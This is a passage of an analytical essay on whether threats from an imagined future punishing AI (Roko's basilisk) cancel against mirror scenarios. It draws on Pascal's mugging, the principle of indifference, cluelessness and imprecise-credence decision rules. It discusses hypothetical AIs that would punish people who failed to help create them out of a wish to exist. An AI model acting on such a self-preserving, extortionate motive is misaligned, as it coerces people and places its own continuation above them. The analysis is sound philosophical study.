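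*Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises a difficulty for Vassar's view. Describing a god who punishes people for being Christians requires describing Christianity and then adding a little more. If the addition takes one bit, Solomonoff induction gives the reversed hypothesis half the starting probability of the original, which would leave a remainder of 500 units in the worked example. The extra bit may not be necessary, but the post argues that equal probability isn't obvious. According to the post, the many other religious hypotheses probably don't all cancel exactly either.

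Yudkowsky returned to exact balance in a dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A physicist has found equations implying that people alive today could affect a googolplex of future lives (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros). When her colleague refuses to believe that anyone could have so much influence, she suggests that perhaps everything she does is exactly balanced, "down to the googolth decimal point or so", and he asks how that would work. It's a fair question for anyone who says that two AI scenarios balance exactly. Two coins from the same mint have matching odds because the same process made them, and two imagined AIs with opposite policies would need some comparable reason to match.

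Cancellation doesn't always have to be exact when the stakes are limited, though. A commenter on the 2007 post wrote that "any imperfection in the mirror" leaves a wager worth taking, which is true if the stakes are unlimited. In the worked example, an imperfection of 0.05 per cent leaves half a unit, which is less than the loss from complying. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pascal's Muggle* that stakes no larger than the known universe don't cause the problem he had in mind. The problem requires numbers built by repeated exponentiation, which grow much faster than the descriptions needed to specify them.

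### Three meanings of "cancel"

People who say that opposite AIs cancel may mean any of three things, and each needs different support.

They may mean that the scenarios are exactly balanced, so that *pH* equals *qM*. In that case even the smallest loss from complying is enough to make refusing the better choice, and the size of the penalties makes no difference. A 2023 blog post, *Re: Pascal's Mugging*, argues this way. The mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, and the post gives the same probability to 1,000 quadrillion miserable days, since "anything's possible" is the only support for either. But a shared lack of evidence doesn't show that two probabilities are equal. Suppose Pascal gives the happy outcome a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, so that the offer is worth an expected 100 happy days. If the miserable outcome is one per cent less likely,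 the net expected gain is one happy day, which could well be worth more than a wallet.

They may instead mean that the scenarios are close enough for the cost of complying to settle the choice, so *pH* and *qM* can differ as long as the difference is smaller than *c*. This is the most practical of the three claims, and the only one that requires an estimate of how big the difference could be. To make this claim about the worked example, someone has to be confident that the probabilities agree to within 0.1 per cent, or that the mirror is more likely.

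Or they may mean that the balance is unknown. Interstice took this position in the exchange with Horosphere, and Duncan reached a similar conclusion about the gods of Christians and sceptics. This claim is the easiest to defend and the least useful on its own. A person who can't tell whether the remainder is plus 10 or minus 10 can't use the inequality to decide what to do. They need a further principle, such as treating two possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour either, and it is disputed whether any such principle applies here.

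If nobody knows which AI is more likely, the balance between the two threats is unknown, but it doesn't follow that complying is exactly as dangerous as refusing. Defenders of the threat can make the reverse mistake by showing that an exact balance is improbable and concluding that complying is prudent. An inexact balance might favour refusing, or the remaining difference might be too small to make complying worthwhile.

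### The many-muggers defence

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), the philosophers Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan try to show that cancelling works without any change to standard expected utility theory. They write a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue in which the mugger says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can magically deliver any finite number of days of bliss. Pascal is devoted to expected utility and won't ignore a possible outcome merely because it is improbable.

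The mugger keeps asking how likely he is to deliver what he promises. Pascal tries four kinds of answer and ends up in what he calls a quadrilemma:

- He can give every promise at least some minimum probability, however extravagant the promise is. The mugger then only has to promise enough.
- He can let the probability fall as fast as the promised reward rises, so that no single promise is worth his wallet. But the mugger's boss can bring in more and more muggers who silently make the same promise, and the expected reward then grows without limit. Pascal compares this to the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing bet with unlimited expected winnings.
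- He can make the probability fall much faster than the reward rises. This protects the wallet, but he has to revise his probabilities each time the mugger improves the story, and his only reason for the revision is that he wants to keep his money.
- He can refuse to give probabilities at all. He then has to explain why he gives them for other things, and he has no explanation.

As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a stranger asks how anyone knows that the mugger's companions are on the mugger's side. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own offer relies on the principle that anything possible has some probability. When asked for the probabilities of all the wonderful things that might happen if Pascal declines, the mugger complains that there are too many to think of.

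Hiller and Hasan call a possibility decision-theoretically salient once it has entered a person's calculation, even if only as one member of a long series. The mugger makes remote rewards for paying salient, but not the equally remote rewards for refusing. Expected utility theory requires Pascal to consider both, so he is applying the theory, not making an exception to it, when he adds the missing outcomes. Threat scenarios have the same effect. A person who has just read about Roko's basilisk is thinking about one remote punishment for refusing, and has probably never thought about the remote punishments for complying.

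The stranger's rule is that Pascal can discount a newly salient possibility if he realises he had overlooked a symmetrical one that cancels its expected value. If a series of possibilities becomes salient, he needs an overlooked series that he can match with it one to one. The two possibilities in each pair must have the same probability and the same reward. He can then ignore them because they cancel, not because their probabilities are small.

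Pascal's first, cruder approach was to give every scenario that breaks the known laws of nature the same minimum probability. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others and so must be less likely. If two are independent, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Pascal answers that they aren't independent, because if the laws of nature fail once, they might fail again, but the stranger sides with the mugger. Pairing avoids the problem because it lets probabilities vary from pair to pair. In the stranger's example, the wallet might grow wings and fly into a sink. It is more likely to reach the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home, but correspondingly more likely to reach Pascal's if Pascal keeps it. The mugger objects that the two chances may not match, since his sink is probably bigger.

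### Objections in the dialogue

The mugger accuses Pascal of rounding small probabilities down to zero. Pascal denies it and gives the example of driving. The emissions from a single journey have a slight chance of making the world worse and a slight chance of making it better, but the chance of making it worse is greater. He counts even this small difference as a reason not to go on frivolous drives.

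The mugger points out that any large probability can be divided into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out in slightly more than ten seconds, and the probability that he does it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. If Pascal ignores minute probabilities, he ought to stay where he is. Pascal steps back and says that the total danger is lower farther away. The stranger thinks Pascal is right to step back but gives the wrong reason, because the test should work for each possibility separately. Pascal is less likely to be hit at each of those moments if he has moved away, so none of them has a symmetrical possibility to cancel it, and he may not discount any of them.

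The mugger also says that his word should count for something. The reply, given by the stranger and in a footnote, uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A being who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so demanding it is evidence that the mugger lacks such powers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability he has them starts at one in a million, and that beings with such powers are a thousand times less likely than ordinary people to make this demand. The probability then falls to about one in a billion. This lowers the expected payoff of handing over the wallet, but it doesn't do much to balance it against the expected payoff of refusing, because a companion who rewarded Pascal for refusing would need the same sort of powers, and evidence against such powers lowers both.

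Hiller and Hasan also consider an offer that, like a punishing AI's threat, nobody has made. Their mugger tells readers they can imagine him as the next person they'll meet, with a secret offer in return for their wallet. The stranger later replies that readers are just as likely to receive bliss from going about their ordinary business.

### How much the pairing proves

The weak point of the defence is the move from pairs to totals. The stranger first claims that each unlikely outcome has an equal partner, then only that the two sets have the same total expected value. Finally, he concedes that some possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but says that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set than from the other. Pascal therefore no longer knows that the totals are equal, yet he still acts as if they were. To justify this, he needs the principle that two totals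 are equal when there is no reason to think one is larger. The stranger admits that if the totals were unequal, Pascal perhaps should accept the offer.

Hiller and Hasan acknowledge that Yudkowsky did not think rival possibilities solved the problem. They don't specify how closely the totals must agree, and the mugger could ask about that next. If paying has an expected reward of 100 happy days and refusing has 99, their rule for discounting doesn't apply.

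Hiller and Hasan say their defence answers Balfour's version of the mugging, in which the mugger appeals to humanity's long-term future, only where small risks to future people have symmetrical counterparts. They believe that some do. The same limit applies to AI. If evidence about how AIs work makes one kind of punishing AI more likely than its opposite, the case is more like driving than like the mugging, and nobody is entitled to ignore the difference in probability.

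A commenter on *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* proposes a test of sincerity. He imagines learning from a completely trustworthy source that either the Catholic God exists or no god does. He would still think the Wager a bad deal, so he considers it dishonest to say that rival gods are what defeats it. Someone who dismisses the basilisk because of mirror scenarios can likewise ask whether they would comply if there were no such scenarios. If they would still refuse, they have another reason for refusing, perhaps a better one. This doesn't make the reply from mirror scenarios unsound, but it means that a flaw in that reply might not change what they should do.

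### Are many scenarios better than one?

A single named mirror is easy to criticize, because a critic who finds one flaw in the AI's motive can conclude that *q* is too low. Many unnamed scenarios seem safer, since errors in some estimates might offset errors in others, but that depends on how a person's errors are related.

In the worked example, the expected loss is 1,000 units on each side. If there is one scenario on each side and each estimate is typically wrong by 10 per cent, or 100 units, the typical error in the difference is about 141 units, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If each side's 1,000 units are divided equally among 100 scenarios with independent errors of 10 per cent, overestimates and underestimates partly offset one another, and the typical error falls to about 14 units. That is still 14 times the 1 unit lost by complying.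 Reducing the error to 1 unit would take about 20,000 independent scenarios on each side.

This calculation assumes that the scenarios share a fixed amount of expected harm. If each new scenario instead adds another 1,000 units, a hundred on each side typically differ by about 1,414 units. The mismatch has shrunk from about 14 per cent of the total to 1.4 per cent. But the loss from complying is measured in units, and relative to that loss the mismatch is ten times larger. So having countless possibilities on both sides isn't enough to show that they cancel.

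Correlated errors are a bigger problem. Suppose the two sides seem to match exactly, but one mistaken assumption makes every mirror scenario look one per cent more likely than it should. If each side totals 1,000 units, the true remainder is about 10 units whether there is one pair or a million, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't offset each other. Such an assumption is easy to find. If Horosphere is right that AIs are more likely to want to exist than not, this favours many scenarios in which AIs punish people for not helping, and someone who had overlooked it would have made the same error in every pair. Such an error is also harder to notice in unnamed scenarios, because nobody has described the AIs' motives.

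Some shared errors, such as those about whether AIs will exist, can't upset an exact balance. Every scenario on both sides requires somebody to build a very powerful AI. If a person has overestimated the chance of that by a factor of two, correcting the mistake halves both totals. Equal totals stay equal, and totals of 1,000 and 990 become 500 and 495, which reduces the remainder from 10 units to 5. Errors about what AIs would want, however, can upset an exact balance.

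The argument that the two scenarios cancel may also contain an error. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a LessWrong post, considers a model that gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. If the model might be faulty, we should be less confident than that in a win. A fault is more likely to have made the figure too high than too low, because without the model there was little reason to be so far from even odds.

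The same caution applies to a proof that two AI scenarios balance. Suppose a person is 99 per cent sure that the proof is sound, but thinks that if it fails, the mirror is only half as likely as the threat. In the worked example, a failed proof would then leave a remainder of 500 units. A one per cent chance of 500 units comes to 5, so complying is still worthwhile, because it loses only 1. If they thought the mirror would be one and a half times as likely as the threat if the proof failed, the expected remainder would be minus 5 and they should refuse. They can't learn from the proof which to expect.

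## Whether ignorance makes opposite scenarios equally likely

A person who can't tell which of two threats is greater might conclude from that ignorance that they are equally probable. The principle of indifference allows this, since it requires equal credence in mutually exclusive possibilities when a person has no more reason to believe one than another. If you know nothing about a coin or how it will be tossed, the principle gives heads and tails a credence of one half each, because any other figure would be arbitrary. Applied to punishing AIs, it would make *p* equal to *q*. If the penalties were also equal, even the smallest burden of complying would be reason enough to refuse.

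But the probabilities depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf where every cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red has a probability of one half. If each colour is a separate possibility, red's probability is one divided by the number of colours, which depends on whether turquoise counts as its own colour or as a kind of blue. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, where a partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities.

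### Dividing up the possible AIs

Suppose that a powerful AI will exist and that nobody knows how it will treat people who helped it or refused to. The table takes five lists of possible AIs and divides the probability equally among the AIs on each list.

| AIs on the list | Reason to help | Reason to refuse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes refusers; punishes helpers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Punishes refusers to hasten its creation; punishes refusers out of spite; punishes helpers | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
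| Punishes refusers; punishes helpers; indifferent to what people did | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Punishes refusers; punishes helpers; indifferent; rewards refusers | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Punishes refusers; punishes helpers; indifferent; rewards refusers; rewards helpers | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Adding an indifferent AI makes both threats less likely but leaves them balanced. Adding one that rewards refusers makes refusing the better choice, by 250,100 units if the penalty and reward are 1,000,000 units each and helping means a loss of 100 units. The second list covers the same AIs as the first but divides those that punish refusers by motive. This makes helping better by about 333,000 units, even though the second list adds no information about AI.

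The last list looks the most natural because every AI on it that responds to people's conduct has an opposite. Anyone who prefers it for that reason already assumes that an AI and its opposite deserve equal credence, which the principle was supposed to establish.

Some quantities have no natural divisions. Suppose a car took between one and two minutes to cover a mile. If all times in that range are equally likely, the chance that it took less than a minute and a half is one half. But the car's speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and if all speeds in that range are equally likely, that same chance is two thirds. How strongly an AI cares about its own existence is also a matter of degree, and nobody knows the right scale for it.

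Many philosophers have responded by abandoning the principle of indifference, but Greaves thinks this goes too far. To estimate how likely a patient who tests positive is to have a disease, doctors need a starting probability, and statisticians often choose a "flat" one that favours no hypothesis. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Elinor Mason similarly argues that practical reasoning needs the principle even though we can't defend it independently. If Greaves and Mason are right, some restricted version of the principle must be true, but it may or may not cover punishing AIs.

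### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman made the principle important to ethics in 2000, with an argument against judging acts by their consequences. An act's consequences continue for as long as history does, and we know almost none of them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a story about Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

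Much smaller acts have the same problem. Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and which children they conceive. Those children then do things that other children would not have done. These eventual effects probably matter far more than the help itself.

The good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out in fact. If each is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will be about 8 units from zero on average after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000. But the *expected* difference in these effects between helping and not helping can still be zero. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exactly parallel story in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal credence,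 so they cancel in expectation and the choice depends only on the benefit of the help itself.

Lenman rejected this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, offers a more modest defence. If somebody mentions remote effects to a person who expects to save one life, that person can keep their estimate without any general principle, simply by pointing out that nobody has given them a good reason to change it. Someone who expects to lose 100 units by helping an AI and to achieve nothing could answer the basilisk threat in the same way, although a defender of the threat would say that the AI's wish to exist is a good reason to change the estimate.

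Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think one act will have better remote effects, different reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding might also weaken people's demands that their own governments provide health care. The arguments on one side are not mirror images of those on the other. Inconclusive arguments for and against a claim don't make it 50 per cent likely, so the principle of indifference is no help. (A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves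 believes.)

Some worries about a punishing AI are simple because the opposite scenarios are equally likely. Buying a coffee causes countless small delays that will change who is born and who goes into AI research, and so perhaps which AI people build. But buying it is as likely to bring about a particular AI as not buying it, so nobody needs to consider the AI's wishes when deciding. Likewise, if no motive is given for either, an AI that punishes helpers is as likely as one that punishes refusers.

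Scenarios that include motives are harder to compare. The usual reason to expect punishment for refusing is that an AI would want to exist, while the best-known reason to expect punishment for yielding is that some AIs would want to discourage threats. These reasons aren't simple opposites, and it's unclear how to weigh them. The principle of indifference therefore can't establish that *p* equals *q*, but this isn't evidence that *p* is larger.

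### The chess engine

In an exchange with Horosphere on LessWrong, Interstice argued that we have no idea what an extorting AI would want us to do, and that the truth is probably stranger than anything anyone has imagined. Horosphere answered that unpredictable things can still have unequal probabilities. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish or AlphaZero, two chess programs that play far better than any human, but that doesn't make them as likely to sacrifice a queen as a pawn.

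Interstice replied that people have a good theory of chess and long experience of playing it, but have neither for acausal bargaining. Interstice added that a superintelligence might have been through the equivalent of millions of years of history and several revolutions in its understanding of the world. Horosphere thought experience was unnecessary, because the rules of chess are simple and knowing them is enough to see that a queen is usually worth more than a pawn.

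The chess example does show that an AI's options aren't equally likely just because we can't predict what it will do. But the prediction about the queen depends on knowing what the program is trying to achieve. In losing chess, a variant in which players win by getting rid of their pieces, we couldn't use the usual values of the queen and the pawn to predict what a program will give away. We don't know what a future AI's goal will be. Horosphere believes that most AIs would want to exist whatever their other goals. That may be true, but the chess example is no evidence for it, and Horosphere would need a further argument to show that an AI that wants to exist would punish people.

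Interstice asked whether we know too little to be confident about what extorters want. Horosphere agreed, but denied that the probabilities therefore cancel. Horosphere is right, because ignorance is a reason to be cautious about any estimate but doesn't make two estimates equal. This still gives us no reason to comply with the extorters.

Horosphere also asked whether "no idea" meant that reasoning about the question is as likely to make our guesses worse as better. If reasoning helps even slightly, perhaps we should follow our best guess. Anthony DiGiovanni considers a similar argument in *Cluelessness*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post summarising his own work on the subject. He replies that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about such remote matters tend to be correct, and that they may instead reflect which hypotheses we happen to think of. For example, more people think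 of the basilisk than of its mirrors because the basilisk is famous.

### When the evidence doesn't single out a number

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is one third, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds. Some philosophers think a rational person should adopt that whole range, called an imprecise credence, instead of choosing a number from it. Philosophers usually represent an imprecise credence as a set of probability functions, each of which gives a precise probability to every possibility.

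Suppose *p* and *q* could each be anywhere between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸, each penalty is 10¹² units, and complying costs 1 unit. The expected loss is then between 1 and 10,000 units from refusing and between 2 and 10,001 from complying. Complying is better by 9,998 units if *p* is at the top of its range and *q* at the bottom, and refusing is better by 10,000 if the reverse is true. So neither act has the higher expected utility throughout the range.

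This assumes that *p* and *q* can vary separately. Mogensen describes a case from the philosopher James Joyce in which they can't. Someone picks a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. You know nothing about the chosen coin's bias, but your credence in each side should still be exactly one half. If a similar arrangement guaranteed that *q* equalled *p*, refusing would be better by 1 unit for every value of *p* in the range. Cancellation therefore requires a reason for *p* and *q* to match, but not precise probabilities.

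Knowing which probability is larger might not settle the choice either. If *q* were always one per cent below *p*, complying would be better only where *p* was above 10⁻¹⁰. But if complying meant giving up more than 9,999 units, refusing would be better throughout the range, even if *p* and *q* varied separately.

Expected utility theory requires a single set of probabilities, so philosophers have proposed other rules for imprecise credences. Greaves and Mogensen discuss the ones in this table.

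| Rule | When an act is permissible | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No single alternative is better under every probability function | Both acts are permissible |
| Liberal rule | It is the best act under at least one function | Both acts are permissible |
| Restrictive rule | No alternative is better under any function | Neither act is permissible |
| Supervaluational rule | Every function ranks it at least as high as the alternatives; if only some do, it is indeterminate | Indeterminate for both |
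| Γ-maximin | Its lowest expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative | Only refusing is permissible |

None of these rules requires the person in the example to comply. Only Γ-maximin (also written Γ-maxmin) requires refusing, because it compares only the worst cases, a loss of 10,000 units for refusing and 10,001 for complying. If the top of the range for *q* were one per cent lower, the worst case for complying would be a loss of 9,901 units, and the rule would require compliance. Mogensen objects that the rule makes people act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. For someone frightened of a punishing AI, it would also make the choice depend on the two estimates they have least reason to trust.

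Maximality and the liberal rule can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose a person could help half-heartedly, which would halve both the loss from helping and the penalty each AI would impose, but indecision would lose them a further 5 units. Half-hearted help is always 5 units worse than the average of the other two options, so it is never the best one and the liberal rule forbids it. But maximality permits it, because neither helping fully nor refusing beats it throughout the range.

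### How much maximality permits

Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct. He applies it to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. The malaria charity seems much better for anyone who wants to do the most good. But saving lives might slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and that effect could outweigh everything else. If some reasonable probability functions favour Make-A-Wish, a person who follows maximality doesn't have to prefer the malaria charity.

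Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual ranking of the charities is right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports it without understating how uncertain we are. Anyone who relies on maximality to justify ignoring the basilisk has to accept this result as well. The rule permits them to refuse, but it also permits many other things, including complying when that would require little sacrifice.

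*A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's work, objects that the rule wastes information. Suppose the probability that pausing AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction is between 0.45 and 0.65. Most of that range lies above one half, but maximality permits supporting a pause, opposing it and doing neither, just as it would if the range were 0.35 to 0.55. The rule depends only on whether the extremes disagree. Similarly, a person might find that refusing was better almost everywhere in their range, and maximality would still permit them to comply.

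"Almost everywhere" is hard to measure, though. Averaging over a range requires choosing how much weight to give each part of it, which is the problem of multiple partitions again. Spreading the weight evenly over the numbers between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ gives an average of about five in a billion. Giving equal weight to each power of ten gives about one in a billion. Someone who treated *p* one way and *q* the other would find one AI nearly five times as likely as the other, even with the same range for both. A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* doubts that a set of probability functions contains any useful information beyond what is true of every function in it.

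Another objection is that maximality can allow a series of choices that leaves a person worse off. Mogensen discusses an example from Adam Elga in which one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the range of credence is wide enough, maximality allows a person to decline the first bet and then the second, giving up the certain $5. It could also allow someone to spend money helping an AI one year and more money hindering it the next. A person can avoid this by choosing one policy and keeping to it, and refusing is the cheaper policy.

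### A tie, or no comparison

The small-improvement test relies on the fact that when two options are exactly tied, any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. Buridan's ass, for example, had two equally good piles of hay, and adding a handful to one would have made it the better choice. So if a small improvement leaves a choice as unclear as before, the options weren't tied.

Mogensen draws the same distinction in terms of probability functions. A person is indifferent between two acts if the acts have equal expected utility under every function. If one act has higher expected utility under some functions and lower under others, the person has no determinate preference and is therefore not indifferent.

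Suppose somebody offers the person in the earlier example 5 units for refusing. Complying is now better by 9,993 units at one extreme, and refusing is better by 10,005 at the other. The offer makes refusing more attractive under every function, but complying is still better under some of them. The two acts were therefore not tied before the offer, because the extra 5 units would have broken a tie.

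The mirror reply usually works only if the opposing threats balance exactly. If they do, even a small burden of complying makes refusing better. If nobody can compare the threats, a small burden doesn't settle which choice is better. Having no idea which AI is more likely therefore makes refusing permissible under maximality, but it doesn't show that complying would be a mistake.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2026 post proposed that if we are clueless, it doesn't matter what we do, so we should act as if we were not. This reasoning can support either complying or refusing, depending on which AI a person already suspects is likelier. A worried person could argue that complying does no harm if the two AIs can't be compared, and that if they can, perhaps the basilisk is likelier. Someone who suspects that the mirror is likelier could use the same argument to refuse. DiGiovanni adds that being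 clueless about total consequences doesn't make everything pointless, because people still have reasons to be honest and compassionate. Those reasons don't depend on what a future AI would want.

Greaves finds the same structure in decisions about which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. Each choice has good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement, accept that the choice is partly arbitrary and act. She regards being paralysed by every such decision as close to a mental illness rather than a sign of superior rationality.

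### Possibilities nobody has thought of

When we give *p* and *q* ranges, we still assume that we know what the possibilities are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we often don't, because there are possible futures that we haven't conceived of or can describe only vaguely. He calls this unawareness. He tries to include these futures in a modified form of expected value and concludes that people who want to do the most good for everyone can't tell which strategy is better. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, criticises Mogensen for leaving out such unknown considerations and so understating the uncertainty.

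DiGiovanni argues that discovering one possibility should change our beliefs about the ones we haven't discovered, so we can't assume that those cancel out just because we don't know which side they favor. Someone who had only considered AIs that want to exist, and then came across the bored AI in Roth's story, should suspect that they have missed other motives too. A commenter objected that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that new information may suggest several corrections in different directions, with no clear overall result, and that this is different from having no information.

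Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2025 that unawareness is no deeper a problem than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information but can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni distinguishes the two because we can say exactly which outcomes we are trading off under ordinary uncertainty, but we can't do this for outcomes nobody has described. Other critics observe that people cope with unawareness every day. Someone deciding whether to move to a new city can't list everything that might happen there, but few would call them clueless about the decision.

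DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. His argument concerns the good of everyone, everywhere, for all time, whereas a person worried about a punishing AI may care only about what happens to them. That narrower question avoids many unknowns, but it still depends on which AIs might exist and what they would want. Without independent evidence about those motives, the comparison fails his test, since splitting one AI into two with different motives was enough to reverse the advice.

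## Reasons to think one scenario likelier than its opposite

Nobody can list every possible AI, but we can ask what would have to happen for a particular threat to come true. A very powerful AI would have to exist, have a motive for punishing people who refused to help it, be able to identify them, and actually punish them when it is too late to change what they did. Multiplying the probabilities of these four steps, each given the earlier ones, gives *p*, the probability that the threat comes true. The same calculation for an AI that punishes helpers gives *q*.

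| Step | AI that punishes refusers | AI that punishes helpers |
|---|---|---|
| A very powerful AI exists | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It has the motive | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| It can identify the person | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It follows through | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All four | 5 in 100 million | 2.5 in 100 million |

The threat is twice as likely as its opposite only because its motive is twice as likely. The other three factors are the same for both scenarios, so they cancel out of the ratio. A person can therefore compare the two scenarios without an opinion about whether superintelligent AI will arrive.

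A symmetry breaker is a reason to think a threat scenario more or less likely than its mirror. Expecting a superintelligent AI to exist raises the probability of both scenarios by the same factor, so it doesn't break the symmetry. If the first row of the table, the probability that such an AI exists, rises from 0.5 to 1, the totals become 10 and 5 in 100 million, and the threat is still exactly twice as likely as its mirror. This expectation was part of Horosphere's reason for thinking that the basilisk broke the symmetry in a way that Pascal's mugger did not.

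The difference between the totals, however, doubles from 2.5 to 5 in 100 million, and the decision depends on that difference. If each penalty is a billion units and helping means losing 40 units, helping at first reduces the expected punishment by only 25 units, which isn't enough to justify it. Once the AI is certain to exist, the reduction is 50 units, so helping becomes the better choice. If the motives had been the other way round, the same news about AI would have strengthened the case for refusing. Evidence that superintelligence is coming therefore makes it more important to know which motive is likelier, but it doesn't help us work out which one is.

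Even a very strong symmetry breaker may not justify helping the AI. If the mirror scenario were impossible, helping would reduce the expected punishment by 50 units using the table's figures, or by 100 if the AI were certain to exist. Anyone who would lose more than that by helping should refuse.

Some of the factors that look equal may not be. An AI looking for its helpers could search employment records, donations and published code. An AI looking for people who had known about it and done nothing would have to work out what they had read and thought about it. If this made the second AI in the table twice as likely to identify its targets, the two totals would be equal despite the difference in motive. Follow-through could also differ, depending on what each AI would gain from it.

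### An AI is likelier to want to exist than not

Horosphere's main argument is that if most AIs would want to exist, more of them should want people to have helped build them than to have refused. Interstice asked which AIs this argument describes, since there are many possible AIs and making one more likely makes another less likely. Horosphere replied that AIs without human values might form a coalition, but that claim would need its own argument.

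Even if Horosphere is right about what most AIs want, the motive in the table is narrower than a wish to exist, because it is a motive to punish particular people. Imagine 1,000 equally likely AIs, of which 900 want to exist. Of those 900, three would punish people who refused to help, and two would punish people who had helped a rival or given in to a threat. Among the 100 AIs that don't want to exist, one would punish its makers. That makes three AIs on each side, although nine in ten want to exist. These numbers are as invented as the others, but they show that a strong tendency in what AIs want need not produce a similar tendency in whom they punish.

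A wish to survive gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would give the AI a reason to punish people who didn't help create it only if the AI also believed that the punishment would somehow have made its creation more likely. Similarly, nearly everyone wants to go on living, but hardly anyone resents the people who could have introduced their parents sooner.

Horosphere also doubted that every AI has an opposite. An AI might want to fill the universe with round planets covered in water, but an AI with exactly the reverse preferences would be much harder to specify, since it couldn't satisfy them by building "anti-water" planets. That seems right, but a mirror scenario doesn't need opposite values. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with libraries would compete with the first AI for matter, and it could punish the first AI's helpers for that reason alone.

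### The simplest version is likelier

Solomonoff induction favours hypotheses with shorter programs, so a threat starts out 2^*k* times as likely as its opposite if the opposite needs *k* more bits. Ten extra bits would make the threat about a thousand times as likely. Horosphere had a similar idea in mind when arguing that a simple basilisk is more probable than a second AI that punishes people for obeying the first.

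The second AI sounds more complicated because we can't describe it without also describing the basilisk, but not all mirror scenarios are like that. "Punish anyone who gives in to a threat" is a general rule that doesn't mention the basilisk, and "punish those who helped" is, if anything, shorter than "punish those who did not help". Most of the program would be the same in either case, since it would have to specify the AI's intelligence, its world and its means of finding people. Reversing the instruction about whom to punish might change the program's length by about one bit, and it isn't obvious which version would be longer.

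A defender of the threat could answer that we should also count the AI's motive. If punishing refusers follows from a wish to exist, it needs no extra description, whereas punishing helpers requires an additional goal. This is a better argument, but it restates the argument about wanting to exist, so the same doubts apply.

The length of an English description is also a poor guide to the length of the corresponding program. Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Mugging* that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" takes only a few words to say. A program for it would have to specify that our world is a computer simulation, that the machinery outside can simulate vast numbers of people, and that the mugger is in contact with whoever operates it. "Those who did not help" is also a short phrase, but a program would have to define help and specify whether it included paying for safety research, working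 for a rival company or writing an essay about the AI.

Even if we could write both programs, their lengths would depend on the programming language. Changing the language can lengthen one program by several bits without lengthening the other, so a hypothesis with a one-bit advantage in one language may be at a disadvantage in another. The effect of such a change is limited, so an advantage of thousands of bits would remain, but nobody has shown that the basilisk has even a one-bit advantage.

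### The famous version is a focal point

Horosphere suggests that fame makes the basilisk a Schelling point. The term is named after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict. He asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and noon was the usual time.

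Interstice answered that what stands out to humans who know very little about future AI will hardly affect which AI comes to exist. Horosphere agreed but thought that fame could still affect what an AI chose to do. In the table, this moves the advantage from the first row to the second. It also strengthens the argument, because a threat nobody has heard of can't influence anyone, so an AI that punished people to influence them would do better with a well-known threat.

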